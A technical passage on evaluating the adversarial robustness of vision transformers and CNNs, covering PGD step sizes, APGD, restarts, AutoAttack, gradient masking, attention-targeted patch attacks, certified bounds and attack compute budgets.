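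AutoAttack then lowers the scores by another 5.9, 4.8 and 4.8 points. For DeiT-S, about 2,400 images that withstood 100 steps of PGD have an adversarial example within the same perturbation budget. A flat curve shows that more steps of the same kind don't lower the score further, but the attack may still have missed the worst permitted perturbation.

A fixed step size can itself produce a plateau. Suppose the loss rises steadily until a pixel has changed by 0.62 of the budget, then falls steadily. With a step size of 0.5 of the budget, the pixel's change goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1.0. The gradient now points back, so the change alternates between 0.5 and 1.0 from then on. It is no closer to the peak after 200 steps than after one. With a step size of 0.1 of the budget, the change ends up alternating between 0.6 and 0.7 and gets within 0.02 of the peak.

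An attack with smaller steps covers less distance and can get stuck at a minor peak in the loss near its starting point. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 steps of PGD on adversarially trained classifiers of digits and small photographs, using seven step sizes from a hundredth of the budget to twice the budget. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at extremely small step sizes, which did not give better results in the end. Croce and Hein conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

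Bai and colleagues do not state their evaluation step size, so a reader cannot work out the travel ratios for their series. If the step was one gray level, PGD-5 had a ratio of 1.25. If it was half a gray level, the ratio was only 0.63, and PGD-5 starting from the clean image could not have moved any pixel by the full budget. The drop from PGD-5 to PGD-10 may partly reflect longer travel rather than a better search.

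### Letting the attack choose its step size

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to remove the choice of step size. It begins with large steps to explore the permitted range and shortens them when progress stalls. The user sets only the number of steps $T$. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Set the step size $\alpha$ to $2\epsilon$, which is enough to take a pixel from one limit to the other, and make one ordinary PGD step.
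2. At each later step, compute where ordinary PGD would go, $z^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)))$. Then combine that move with the previous one: $x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}(x^t + 0.75\,(z^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1}))$. The second term is called momentum.
3. Keep a copy of the image with the highest loss so far.
4. At certain checkpoints, halve the step size if the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint. Also halve it if the highest loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.
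5. After halving the step size, continue from the saved image with the highest loss.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. The next interval is 19% of the steps, and each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At step 22, APGD keeps its initial step size only if the loss rose in at least 17 of the 22 steps. If it halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, the final step size is 1/128 of the budget.

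Even if APGD halves the step size at every opportunity, the step sizes add up to more than 70 times the budget, so travel distance is not a constraint here. The small steps at the end let APGD settle close to a peak, whereas the fixed step of 0.5 in the one-pixel example kept jumping over it.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist changes of limited size to each pixel. The six versions used three fixed step sizes (a tenth, a quarter and twice the budget), each with and without momentum. All the attacks used 100 steps and five restarts. With the usual loss, APGD lowered robust accuracy more than the best of the six did on 32 of the models.

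APGD was only slightly stronger on average, leaving a robust accuracy of 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the fixed-step version that was most often best, which used momentum and a step size of a quarter of the budget. Its larger benefit is protection against a bad choice of step size. Results for the fixed-step versions depended heavily on the step size, and the best version varied from model to model. Steps of twice the budget did much worse than smaller ones on most models but best on some whose gradients were misleading. Croce and Hein suggest that on those models, large steps act as a kind of guided random search.

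This variation is a reason not to use one fixed step size for every model when comparing architectures. The experiment predates vision transformers, so it doesn't show which step sizes suit them.

APGD also adapts its schedule to $T$. With 1,000 steps, the first phase lasts 220 steps, and the loss rises more slowly than in a 100-step run but ends higher. Because the first 100 steps of a longer run differ from a complete 100-step run, an evaluator who wants to plot accuracy against step count needs to run APGD separately for each count.

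### Restarts

A single run of PGD can end at a local maximum of the loss and miss an adversarial example elsewhere within the budget. The usual remedy is to repeat the attack from several random starting points, since PGD from the clean image takes the same path each time. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right after every run. Averaging the accuracies of the runs would be a mistake, because the attacker needs only one success.

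Suppose that a run succeeds on image $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the other runs. After $R$ runs, the expected robust accuracy is the average over all test images of

$$(1 - p_i)^R$$

For images that the model misclassifies from the start, $p_i$ is 1.

Two models can have the same robust accuracy after one run of an attack and very different robust accuracies after several. Suppose the attack always fails on 40% of model A's images and always succeeds on the rest. On model B, it succeeds half the time on 80% of the images and always on the rest. One run gives a robust accuracy of 40% for both models. Five runs still give 40% for A but only 2.5% for B, because only one in 32 of the images in B's 80% withstands all five. This example is extreme, but it shows why equal numbers of restarts do not guarantee equally strong attacks.

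Restarts help some models more than others. Mądry and colleagues found similar losses across 100,000 random starts, which suggests that extra runs add little. But a small difference in loss can still determine whether the model's prediction changes for an image near the boundary between two classes.

Enough restarts can also make up for the simplicity of an attack. In the tests by Croce and Hein, AutoAttack, a varied set of attacks, lowered the published robust accuracy of 48 out of 49 models. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network whose designers had used a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 steps per image. They reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack.

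### Choosing the settings for each model

An evaluator can't tell in advance which step count and step size will be strongest against a given model. The practical solution is to try several combinations on a subset of the test images, separately for each model:

1. Choose about 1,000 test images at random and use the same ones for every model. Images that a model already misclassifies need no attack.
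2. Run PGD from a random start for 200 steps with step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$, $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$. The smallest of these gives a travel ratio of 20, so no pixel runs out of distance.
3. Record the first step at which each image fools the model. With a fixed step size, one run of 200 steps then gives the robust accuracy for every smaller step count as well.
4. If accuracy still falls by more than a chosen tolerance between steps 100 and 200, double the step count. A tolerance of half a point is five images in 1,000. If the smallest or largest step size works best, try one beyond it.
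5. Repeat the best setting from new random starts until further runs find almost no new failures.
6. Run APGD with the same number of steps and restarts, and keep whichever attack leaves the lower accuracy.
7. Attack the full test set with the strongest setting found for each model.

Ten steps would have been too few for Bai and colleagues' models under the half-point tolerance. Between 10 and 50 steps, accuracy fell by 1.7 points for the ReLU ResNet and by 0.7 points for each of the other two models. Between 50 and 100 steps, the change stayed within the tolerance for all three.

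The procedure will often give two models different settings. This is fair if both models get the same perturbation budget, candidate settings and stopping rule, because any adversarial example within the budget is valid however the evaluator found it. If one model gets a much more thorough search than the other, its score will be closer to its true robustness, and it may appear less robust for that reason alone.

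The results of the trial runs can be reused, because an image that failed under any of the settings also counts as a failure in the final result.

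## Checking that the attack is equally strong on every model

Even a well-tuned PGD attack misses some adversarial examples, and it may miss far more of them on one model than on another. To find out, the evaluator has to run a different attack on the same models. Shao and colleagues attacked their undefended models with both PGD-40 and AutoAttack. The table shows some of the models' accuracies, in percent, at an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.001 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The last column is the gap between the PGD-40 and AutoAttack accuracies, in percentage points.

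| Model | Kind | PGD-40 | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | transformer | 63.4 | 59.8 | 3.6 |
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 55.4 | 48.1 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-18 | CNN | 24.9 | 14.3 | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50 variant | CNN | 28.2 | 13.2 | 15.0 |
| DeiT-S, no distillation | transformer | 48.9 | 30.2 | 18.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | 42.4 | 15.9 | 26.5 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | transformer that merges neighbouring tokens | 47.7 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
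| Swin-S | transformer with local windows | 40.0 | 7.9 | 32.1 |

ViT-S/16 leads ResNet-18 by 30.5 points under PGD and 33.8 under AutoAttack. Swin-S is 15.1 points ahead of ResNet-18 under PGD but 6.4 points behind under AutoAttack. ConvNeXt-S's lead over ResNet-18 shrinks from 17.5 points under PGD to 1.6 under AutoAttack, which is within sampling noise.

The gap is small for some transformers and large for others, and the same is true of CNNs, so an evaluator cannot correct PGD scores by subtracting a fixed amount for each family.

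The choice of attack also affects conclusions about parts of a network. Shao and colleagues tested a hybrid in which a ResNet processes the image before a ViT-B/16 does. The hybrid scores 3.4 points lower than the plain ViT-B/16 under PGD, but 12.1 points lower under AutoAttack. They argue that adding convolutional layers improves clean accuracy but reduces robustness. Testing with PGD alone would have missed most of that reduction.

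### Does weak optimization explain the ViT's lead?

Shao and colleagues considered whether PGD had failed to optimize well against ViTs. They plotted the cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss) against the number of PGD steps for ViT-S/16 and ResNet-18. The ViT's loss levelled off at a much lower value than the ResNet's, and they concluded that insufficient optimization did not explain the ViT's robustness.

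The accuracies at a radius of 0.003 contradict this. ViT-S/16 falls from 24.6% under PGD-40 to 6.0% under AutoAttack, so about three quarters of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of PGD. ResNet-18 was already at only 2.0% and falls to 0.4%, so the ViT's lead shrinks from 22.6 points to 5.6. At a radius of 0.001, the ViT keeps its full lead under AutoAttack.

The loss curves could not have shown this. They cover radii of 0.01 and 0.03, and at 0.01 PGD had already reduced accuracy to 1.0% on ViT-S/16 and 0.1% on ResNet-18. A flat curve also doesn't prove that the attack has reached the maximum loss, since in Croce and Hein's tests PGD with momentum levelled off below APGD's loss at every step size. The loss also depends on the scale of a model's class scores, so a lower loss on one model than on another is not evidence of greater robustness.

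The published results don't show which part of AutoAttack made the difference, because Shao and colleagues report only the combined result. Their PGD attack used a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, while AutoAttack adapts the step size, adds a second loss and includes two attacks of other kinds.

Croce and Hein's comparison of PGD and APGD on 43 defended models also covered a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss explained below. The average robust accuracies, in percent, suggest that the loss matters more than the step size:

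| Attack | Cross-entropy loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step size of a quarter of the budget | 54.84 | 50.47 |
| APGD | 54.00 | 48.53 |

Changing the loss lowers the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while replacing fixed steps with APGD lowers it by 0.8 to 1.9. But none of these models was a vision transformer. To find the cause for Swin-S, an evaluator could run APGD with cross-entropy, then APGD with DLR, then the other attacks, and record how many new failures each attack adds.

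### A discrepancy in the ConvNeXt results

Shao and colleagues give two different PGD scores for ConvNeXt-S at a radius of 0.001. Their main PGD results list 42.4%, but the unfiltered results in their study of image frequencies, which should come from the same attack, list 15.9%. The unfiltered results are identical to the model's AutoAttack scores at this radius and at the larger ones. The same is true for MLP-Mixer, a network with neither convolutions nor self-attention, so someone probably copied the AutoAttack rows by mistake. The mistake changes the ranking, since ConvNeXt-S is 14.2 points ahead of the ResNet-50 variant with a score of 42.4% and 12.3 points behind it with 15.9%.

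The frequency study supports the paper's main explanation for the robustness of ViTs. Shao and colleagues filtered finished PGD perturbations to keep only the fine patterns or only the coarse ones. At a radius of 0.01, the fine patterns alone left ViT-B/16 with 33.4% accuracy and the ResNet-50 variant with 3.3%. The coarse patterns alone left them with 55.8% and 59.0%, respectively. They conclude that ViTs rely less on fine detail, such as edges and lines.

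However, they filtered each perturbation after the attack had finished. PGD did not search for the most harmful fine pattern, so the accuracies of 33.4% and 3.3% may overstate each network's robustness to such patterns by different amounts. Applying the filter at every step would let PGD optimize the filtered perturbation directly.

### How confident predictions hide the gradient

Gradient masking can arise from ordinary arithmetic. A classifier's last layer produces a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Write $\ell_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

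$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x \ell_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x \ell_i$$

The first term lowers the logit of the true class $y$, and the others raise the logits of the wrong classes. If the model gives the true class a probability close to 1, then $1-p_y$ and the $p_i$ of every wrong class are close to zero, and so is the whole gradient.

A small gradient does not by itself harm an $L_\infty$ attack, since PGD uses only the sign. The harm comes from rounding. Take an image with three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 0, the first belonging to the true class. Multiplying all the logits by 10 or 50 never changes which class comes first, so the three classifiers below make the same decision on every image and are equally robust. The table shows the factors that multiply the three logit gradients in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic:

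| Logits | Factor for true class | Factor for second class | Factor for third class | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | −0.133 | 0.117 | 0.016 | −0.5 |
| 40, 20, 0 | 0 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | −0.5 |
| 200, 100, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the second row, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient still pushes the wrong logits up but no longer pushes the right one down. In the third row, the remaining factors are below about $10^{-38}$, which many processors round to zero. The gradient is then zero, so PGD does not move the image.

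Croce and Hein's remedy is the DLR loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{\ell_y - \max_{i \neq y} \ell_i}{\ell_{(1)} - \ell_{(3)}}$$

Here $\ell_{(1)}$ and $\ell_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the true class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, so the loss is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss doesn't change. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either.

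The older Carlini–Wagner loss uses only the numerator of the DLR loss, so it avoids the vanishing probabilities but still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein found that it did up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models and at most 5 points better.

They also showed the effect of logit scale on a defended CIFAR-10 network. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, made the same attack much more effective.

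Gradient masking can also affect undefended networks. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on scanned ballots. For one image, a small ResNet produced logits of 49.218 and −48.582. The second class's probability should have been about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, but the computation returned zero, and the gradient vanished. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.516 and −18.059 still had a usable gradient. In one version of the ResNet, the gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step on all 1,000 test images.

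The researchers then ran APGD with cross-entropy and with a version of DLR. (They used only the numerator, because a problem with two classes has no third-largest logit.) These are the robust accuracies, in percent, of networks that had also trained on ambiguous marks:

| Network | Kind | Cross-entropy, 4/255 | DLR, 4/255 | Cross-entropy, 32/255 | DLR, 32/255 | Cross-entropy, 255/255 | DLR, 255/255 |
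|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CNN | 16.8 | 0 | 64.7 | 0 | 64.4 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | CNN | 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 45.3 | 0 |
| CaiT | transformer | 100 | 100 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Twins | transformer | 24.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 32/255, ResNet-20 beats CaiT by 14.8 points under cross-entropy and loses by 49.9 under DLR. In this case cross-entropy, the weaker loss, overstated the CNN's robustness. The task is unusually easy, with only two classes, and encourages extreme confidence, which we shouldn't expect from every ImageNet classifier. But confidence also depends on training. MixUp's blended labels, for example, discourage extreme confidence, so a difference in training recipe could make cross-entropy weaker against one model than the other.

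An evaluator can detect the problem with little compute by counting zero gradients, or by dividing the logits by 10 or 100 and repeating the attack. If the accuracy falls, the original attack was too weak.

### What the gradient misses in self-attention

Self-attention can weaken PGD without any rounding error. A layer's output for token $i$ is the weighted average $z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. A small change in the image changes both the values $v_j$ and the attention weights $a_{ij}$, so by the product rule

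$$dz_i = \underbrace{\sum_j a_{ij}\,dv_j}_{\text{through the values}} + \underbrace{\sum_j v_j\,da_{ij}}_{\text{through the attention weights}}$$

Let $b_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ be the score that the softmax function turns into the weight $a_{ij}$. Then

$$da_{ij} = a_{ij}\left(db_{ij} - \sum_l a_{il}\,db_{il}\right)$$

If one token has nearly all the attention weight, a small change in the scores barely changes the weights. With only two tokens, whose weights are $a$ and $1-a$, the derivative of the first weight with respect to the difference in scores is $a(1-a)$. This is 0.25 when the weights are equal and 0.0099 when the first weight is 0.99. Yet lowering the difference in scores by 4.6 would reduce that weight from 0.99 to 0.5. The gradient is correct for very small changes but is a poor guide to the effect of larger ones.

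Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, compared the attention-weight and value parts of the gradient in the first six layers of three ViTs and two DeiTs. The median ratio of the attention-weight part to the value part ranged from 0.027 to 0.066. They conclude that PGD treats the attention weights as almost constant and mostly changes the image in ways that act through the values. They used a single natural image, but the result was similar in all five models.

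They then built an attack that targets the attention scores before the softmax function, where the gradient has not yet shrunk. It adds a term to the loss that rewards a high average score between every query and the key of one chosen token:

$$L_{\text{attention}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} b_{j i^*}$$

Here $i^*$ is the token the attacker controls and $n$ is the number of tokens. The attack combines these terms over all heads and layers in a way that favours the largest. A second version uses only the class token's query.

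The attacker could change a single 16-by-16-pixel patch in the top left corner as much as it liked, and nothing else. The patch covers 0.5% of the image and exactly one of the transformer's tokens. These are the accuracies on 1,000 ImageNet images, in percent, with 250 steps for each version of PGD:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| Random search without gradients | 70.8 | 49.8 | 57.3 |
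| PGD | 55.1 | 13.5 | 36.0 |
| PGD with class-token attention loss | not applicable | 2.6 | 33.7 |
| PGD with momentum | 49.0 | 3.1 | 16.8 |
| PGD with momentum and class-token attention loss | not applicable | 0.1 | 13.1 |

Adding the attention loss to plain PGD strengthens the attack, but so does adding momentum, which has nothing to do with self-attention. On ViT-B/16, either one alone lowers accuracy by about 10 or 11 points. On DeiT-B/16, momentum lowers it by 19.2 points and the attention loss by only 2.3. A better general-purpose attack could therefore have found many of the adversarial examples that plain PGD missed.

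PGD may not have the same weakness when it changes the whole image slightly, because an unrestricted patch can move one token's key a long way, whereas a change of 0.001 to each pixel value leaves every token close to where it was. The whole-image results above also do not suggest a special problem with self-attention. ConvNeXt-S, which has no self-attention, shows a gap of 26.5 points between PGD and AutoAttack, compared with 7.3 for ViT-S/16. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the adversarially trained DeiT-S and GELU ResNet-50 both lost 4.8 points between PGD-100 and AutoAttack.

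This evidence is indirect, because most of AutoAttack uses the same gradients through the attention layers and could miss the same adversarial examples. A direct test would be to add the attention loss to a whole-image attack at the usual budget and count how many more images the model misclassifies.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to combine attacks that fail for different reasons. Its standard version has four parts:

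1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps from one starting point.
2. APGD with a targeted DLR loss tries to push the image into a particular wrong class. It makes nine runs of 100 steps, each with a different target class.
3. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong class, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It also tries nine target classes with 100 steps each.
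4. Square Attack changes square regions of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It sees only the model's output and makes up to 5,000 queries.

The targeted loss for a wrong class $t$ is

$$\text{Targeted-DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{\ell_y - \ell_t}{\ell_{(1)} - \left(\ell_{(3)} + \ell_{(4)}\right)/2}$$

Trying several target classes helps because the wrong class with the highest logit on the original image may not be the easiest to reach. An image counts as robust only if all four parts of the attack fail.

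In Croce and Hein's tests, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 points below the published figure for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than the strongest possible attack. Its fixed settings also predate vision transformers, so it may not come equally close to the true robust accuracy of every architecture.

The separate results help show why an attack failed, and this information is lost if only the combined score is published. If the DLR run succeeds on many images where the cross-entropy run failed, the cross-entropy loss was probably at fault. If Square Attack succeeds on images where the other three parts failed, the gradients may be misleading.

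### Checks that can expose a weak attack

An easy way to check an attack is to raise the perturbation budget. At a radius of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other image, so a working attack must bring accuracy to zero. Accuracy should also never rise with the budget, because every perturbation allowed at a small radius is allowed at a larger one. The cross-entropy attack on the ballot classifiers fails both tests, since VGG-16's accuracy fell to zero at 64/255 and then rose to 45.3% at 255/255.

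An attack can pass this check and still be weak at smaller budgets. Shao and colleagues' PGD-40 reduced Swin-S's accuracy to 0.2% at a radius of 0.01, but it badly overstated the same model's accuracy at 0.001.

More steps should not make an attack less successful, so if a single large step fools the model on more images than many small steps do, the gradient is probably misleading. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) used this warning sign on ViTs adapted by prompt tuning, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of additional tokens. These models had seemed robust after existing adversarial training because the usual attack computed gradients without the additional tokens, and so attacked a slightly different network. When the attack included the tokens at every step, robust accuracy fell to about 1%. An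 attack therefore has to compute gradients through the complete classifier, including any added tokens or preprocessing.

As a further check, the evaluator can train or download a second model, attack it, and test the resulting images on the first. If these images fool the first model more often than a direct PGD attack with the same perturbation budget, PGD is missing adversarial examples.

The second model should belong to the same family, because examples made for a CNN can fail against a ViT even if PGD on the ViT is also weak. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) measured transfer between pairs of models on 1,000 images that both classified correctly. On ImageNet, adversarial examples made for a pre-trained ResNet-50 fooled ViT-L/16 only 11.8% of the time. Examples made for ViT-L/16 fooled the ResNet-50 34.3% of the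 time.

Shao and colleagues checked for gradient masking by transferring single-step FGSM examples between their models, and found that examples from CNNs seldom fooled ViTs. This is consistent with robust ViTs, but we would also expect it if the two families had different weaknesses, which limits the test as a check for gradient masking. Their transfers between ViTs are more informative because they succeeded more often.

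Gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack are a third source of evidence. If one of them lowers accuracy more than PGD does, the gradients are suspect. Even if none does, PGD may be weak, because searching without gradients is often much less efficient. Lovisotto and colleagues' random search left DeiT-B/16 with 57.3% accuracy and plain PGD left it with 36.0%, but adding momentum and the attention loss to PGD lowered accuracy to 13.1%.

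Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk also looked for gradient masking in ViTs with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). This attack runs the real model forwards but replaces parts with unusable gradients by smoother approximations on the way back. If masking had crippled PGD, BPDA should have done better. It did worse on every model. These are the results on 1,000 initially correct ImageNet images at a radius of 0.062, or about 16 gray levels:

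| Model | Kind | PGD | BPDA | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 0.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 0.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

This is good evidence against severe masking in these ViTs, since PGD fooled them every time. But the radius is 62 times the 0.001 radius at which Shao and colleagues found their largest gaps. Because PGD reduced accuracy to zero, no attack could have done better, so the experiment can't show whether PGD is equally strong on ViTs and CNNs at small radii.

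### A lower bound to set against the attacks

Every check so far can only lower a model's measured robustness. Randomized smoothing instead gives a lower bound on robustness. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees, with high probability, that no perturbation below a certain Euclidean length can change it. The method doesn't use an attack, so a weak one cannot inflate the result.

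Shao and colleagues applied it to several of their models, adding a network that removes noise from each copy before classification. At a Euclidean radius of 0.4, the correct answer was guaranteed for 44.2% of images with ViT-S/16, 39.2% with ConvNeXt-S and 31.4% with ResNet-50. An $L_\infty$ change of 0.001 on a 224-by-224 image has a Euclidean length of at most 0.39, so the guarantee covers every change allowed in the first table of this section.

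The transformer's lead here doesn't depend on PGD, but it applies to a different classifier, which combines the original network with the noise remover and the vote. The noise remover also worked better for ViT-S/16, which correctly classified 64.8% of the cleaned-up noisy images, compared with 47.8% for the ResNets. Dividing the guaranteed shares by these accuracies gives about 68% for ViT-S/16 and 66% for ResNet-50. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from ViT-S/16 classifying more of the cleaned-up images correctly.

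### When only one model gets a special attack

If researchers design an attack for transformers and run it only on transformers, the comparison with CNNs may be unfair. The attack cannot make a transformer look less robust than it is, but it can tighten the upper bound on the transformer's robustness while leaving the CNN's bound loose. The CNN may then look more robust only because researchers haven't tried as hard to fool it.

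In the patch experiment by Lovisotto and colleagues, the ranking of the models does not depend on the attention loss. With identical PGD and momentum but without that loss, ResNet-50 keeps 49.0% accuracy, DeiT-B/16 16.8% and ViT-B/16 3.1%. Adding the loss widens the gap between the ResNet and the transformers. The position of the patch may matter more, and Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre could do more damage to a CNN than one in the corner.

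Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, provide a better-matched comparison. They paired DeiT-S with ResNet-50 and DeiT-Ti with ResNet-18, trained all four on ImageNet with the DeiT recipe, and gave them the same gradient attack with 10,000 steps. The figures are the percentages of initially correct images that the attack fooled:

| 16-by-16-pixel patches attacked | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ResNet-18 | DeiT-Ti |
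|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 59.3 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 95.8 |
| 4 | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |

The transformers are clearly more vulnerable than the ResNets under the same attack, even without a loss that targets self-attention. Bai and colleagues had found the opposite with textured patches: an undefended DeiT-S did much better than a ResNet-50 trained without CutMix. Gu and colleagues optimized the pixels of each patch directly and trained their ResNets with the DeiT recipe, so the attack, the training, or both could explain the different result.

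Even an identical attack can suit one architecture better. Gu and colleagues aligned their patches with DeiT's input patches, which lets the attacker control a whole token. They also found that the position of the patch hardly mattered for DeiT-Ti, whereas attacks on ResNet-18 succeeded most often near the centre. Testing only one position, such as a corner, could underestimate the CNN's vulnerability, so it would be fairer to let the attacker choose the best position for each model.

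A special attack can also be weaker than an ordinary one. Lovisotto and colleagues tested the loss from an earlier attack, Patch-Fool, which targets the attention weights after the softmax function, where the gradients are small. With momentum, this loss left DeiT-B/16 with 52.9% accuracy, whereas cross-entropy with momentum left it with 16.8%. Their own loss also weakened the attack in one setting, where the version that considers every query raised accuracy from 16.8% to 19.3%. Evaluators should therefore use special attacks in addition to general ones and count an image as a failure if any of them succeeds.

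The lowest accuracy under any known attack is the right measure for choosing a model to deploy, since a real attacker has no reason to treat the two architectures equally. To compare architectures, the evaluator should report results for the common attacks separately from results for attacks designed for one architecture, and make a serious attempt to design an attack for the CNN as well. Suppose a transformer leads by 5 points under the common attacks, and a transformer-specific attack then lowers its accuracy by 8 points. The CNN now leads by 3 points, but that is weak evidence that it is more robust until someone has tried equally hard to break it.

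## Deciding whether larger models get more attack computation

A PGD step usually takes more computation on a large network than on a small one, so attacking both with the same number of steps usually takes more computation on the larger one. To compare robustness, the evaluator should run each attack until it converges, which also usually takes more computation on the larger network. Equal computation is better suited to comparing how much computation it takes to attack each network.

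### The cost of one step

Take a layer whose weight matrix $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns. It turns its input $u$ into $v = Wu$, which takes $mn$ multiplications. On the way back, the gradient $g = \nabla_v L$ arrives from the layer above, and the computer can work out two further gradients from it:

$$\nabla_u L = W^\top g, \qquad \nabla_W L = g\,u^\top$$

Each of these also takes $mn$ multiplications. Training needs both, to update the weights and to pass the gradient to earlier layers, so its backward pass takes about twice as much computation as its forward pass. PGD changes only the image, so it can skip $\nabla_W L$, and its backward pass takes about as much computation as its forward pass.

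If a forward pass takes $F$ FLOPs, a PGD step takes about $2F$ and an ordinary training step about $3F$ per image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses this reasoning to explain why its adversarial training takes nine times the compute of ordinary training. Ten PGD steps and one extra pass on the clean image take $21F$, and the weight update takes another $6F$. The total of $27F$ agrees with the operation count from the paper's software. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) likewise estimates that each attack step on a language model takes as much compute as two forward passes.

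The attack saves this computation only if its code turns off the weight gradients. Otherwise, each step takes $3F$ and produces the same adversarial example.

Self-attention makes a vision transformer's backward pass take slightly more computation than its forward pass. When self-attention multiplies queries by keys, or attention weights by values, both factors depend on the image, so the backward pass needs a gradient for each. These products make up about 3% of the computation in ViT-L/16's forward pass, so its backward pass takes about 3% more computation than its forward pass, which is small enough to ignore when choosing step counts.

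### Forty steps or 163

ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32 have almost the same number of parameters, but Pinto and colleagues put their forward passes at about 61 and 15 billion FLOPs, because smaller patches mean more tokens. At $2F$ per step, the possible comparisons are:

| Comparison | Steps on ViT-L/16 | Steps on ViT-L/32 | FLOPs per image, ViT-L/16 | FLOPs per image, ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 40 | 40 | 4.9 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
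| Equal computation, higher budget | 40 | 163 | 4.9 trillion | 4.9 trillion |
| Equal computation, lower budget | 10 | 40 | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |

The figure of 163 is $40 \times 61/15$. Both FLOP counts are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 156 to 170.

Even when both models get equal computation, the strength of each attack depends on the size of the budget. The higher budget allows a reasonably long attack on both models, but the lower one allows only ten steps on ViT-L/16. Bai and colleagues' networks lost up to another 1.7 points of accuracy between steps 10 and 50.

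An attack with fewer steps also needs a larger step size. At Foolbox's default step size, ten steps can move a pixel by only a third of the perturbation budget, so the attack would be much weaker for reasons mostly unrelated to computation.

The default pair in the 2021 dispute was ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50. With the same number of attack steps on each, the attack on ViT-B/16 uses more than four times as much computation. If ViT-B/16 appears more robust, the reason therefore cannot be that it was attacked with less computation. Equalizing computation would mean fewer steps on ViT-B/16 or more on ResNet-50, and either change would tend to widen ViT-B/16's lead.

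### Choosing the standard from the claim

To support a claim about robustness, attacks should be run until they converge, because true robust accuracy depends on which adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget, not on how long they take to find. Attacking the larger model will often take more computation even when it needs no more steps, because each pass through the model uses more.

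The drawback is the amount of computation, especially if the evaluator also runs AutoAttack. An image that withstands all four of its attacks requires 1,900 gradient steps and up to 5,000 forward-only queries. If a FAB step takes about as much computation as a PGD step, the total is roughly $8{,}800F$, or 110 times that of PGD-40.

When that takes too much computation, attacking fewer images is better than stopping the attacks early. Running 40 steps on 5,000 images takes as much computation as running 200 steps on 1,000. At an accuracy of 50%, the smaller sample raises the sampling error from 0.7 to 1.6 points, but the evaluator can calculate and report that error, unlike the error from stopping early.

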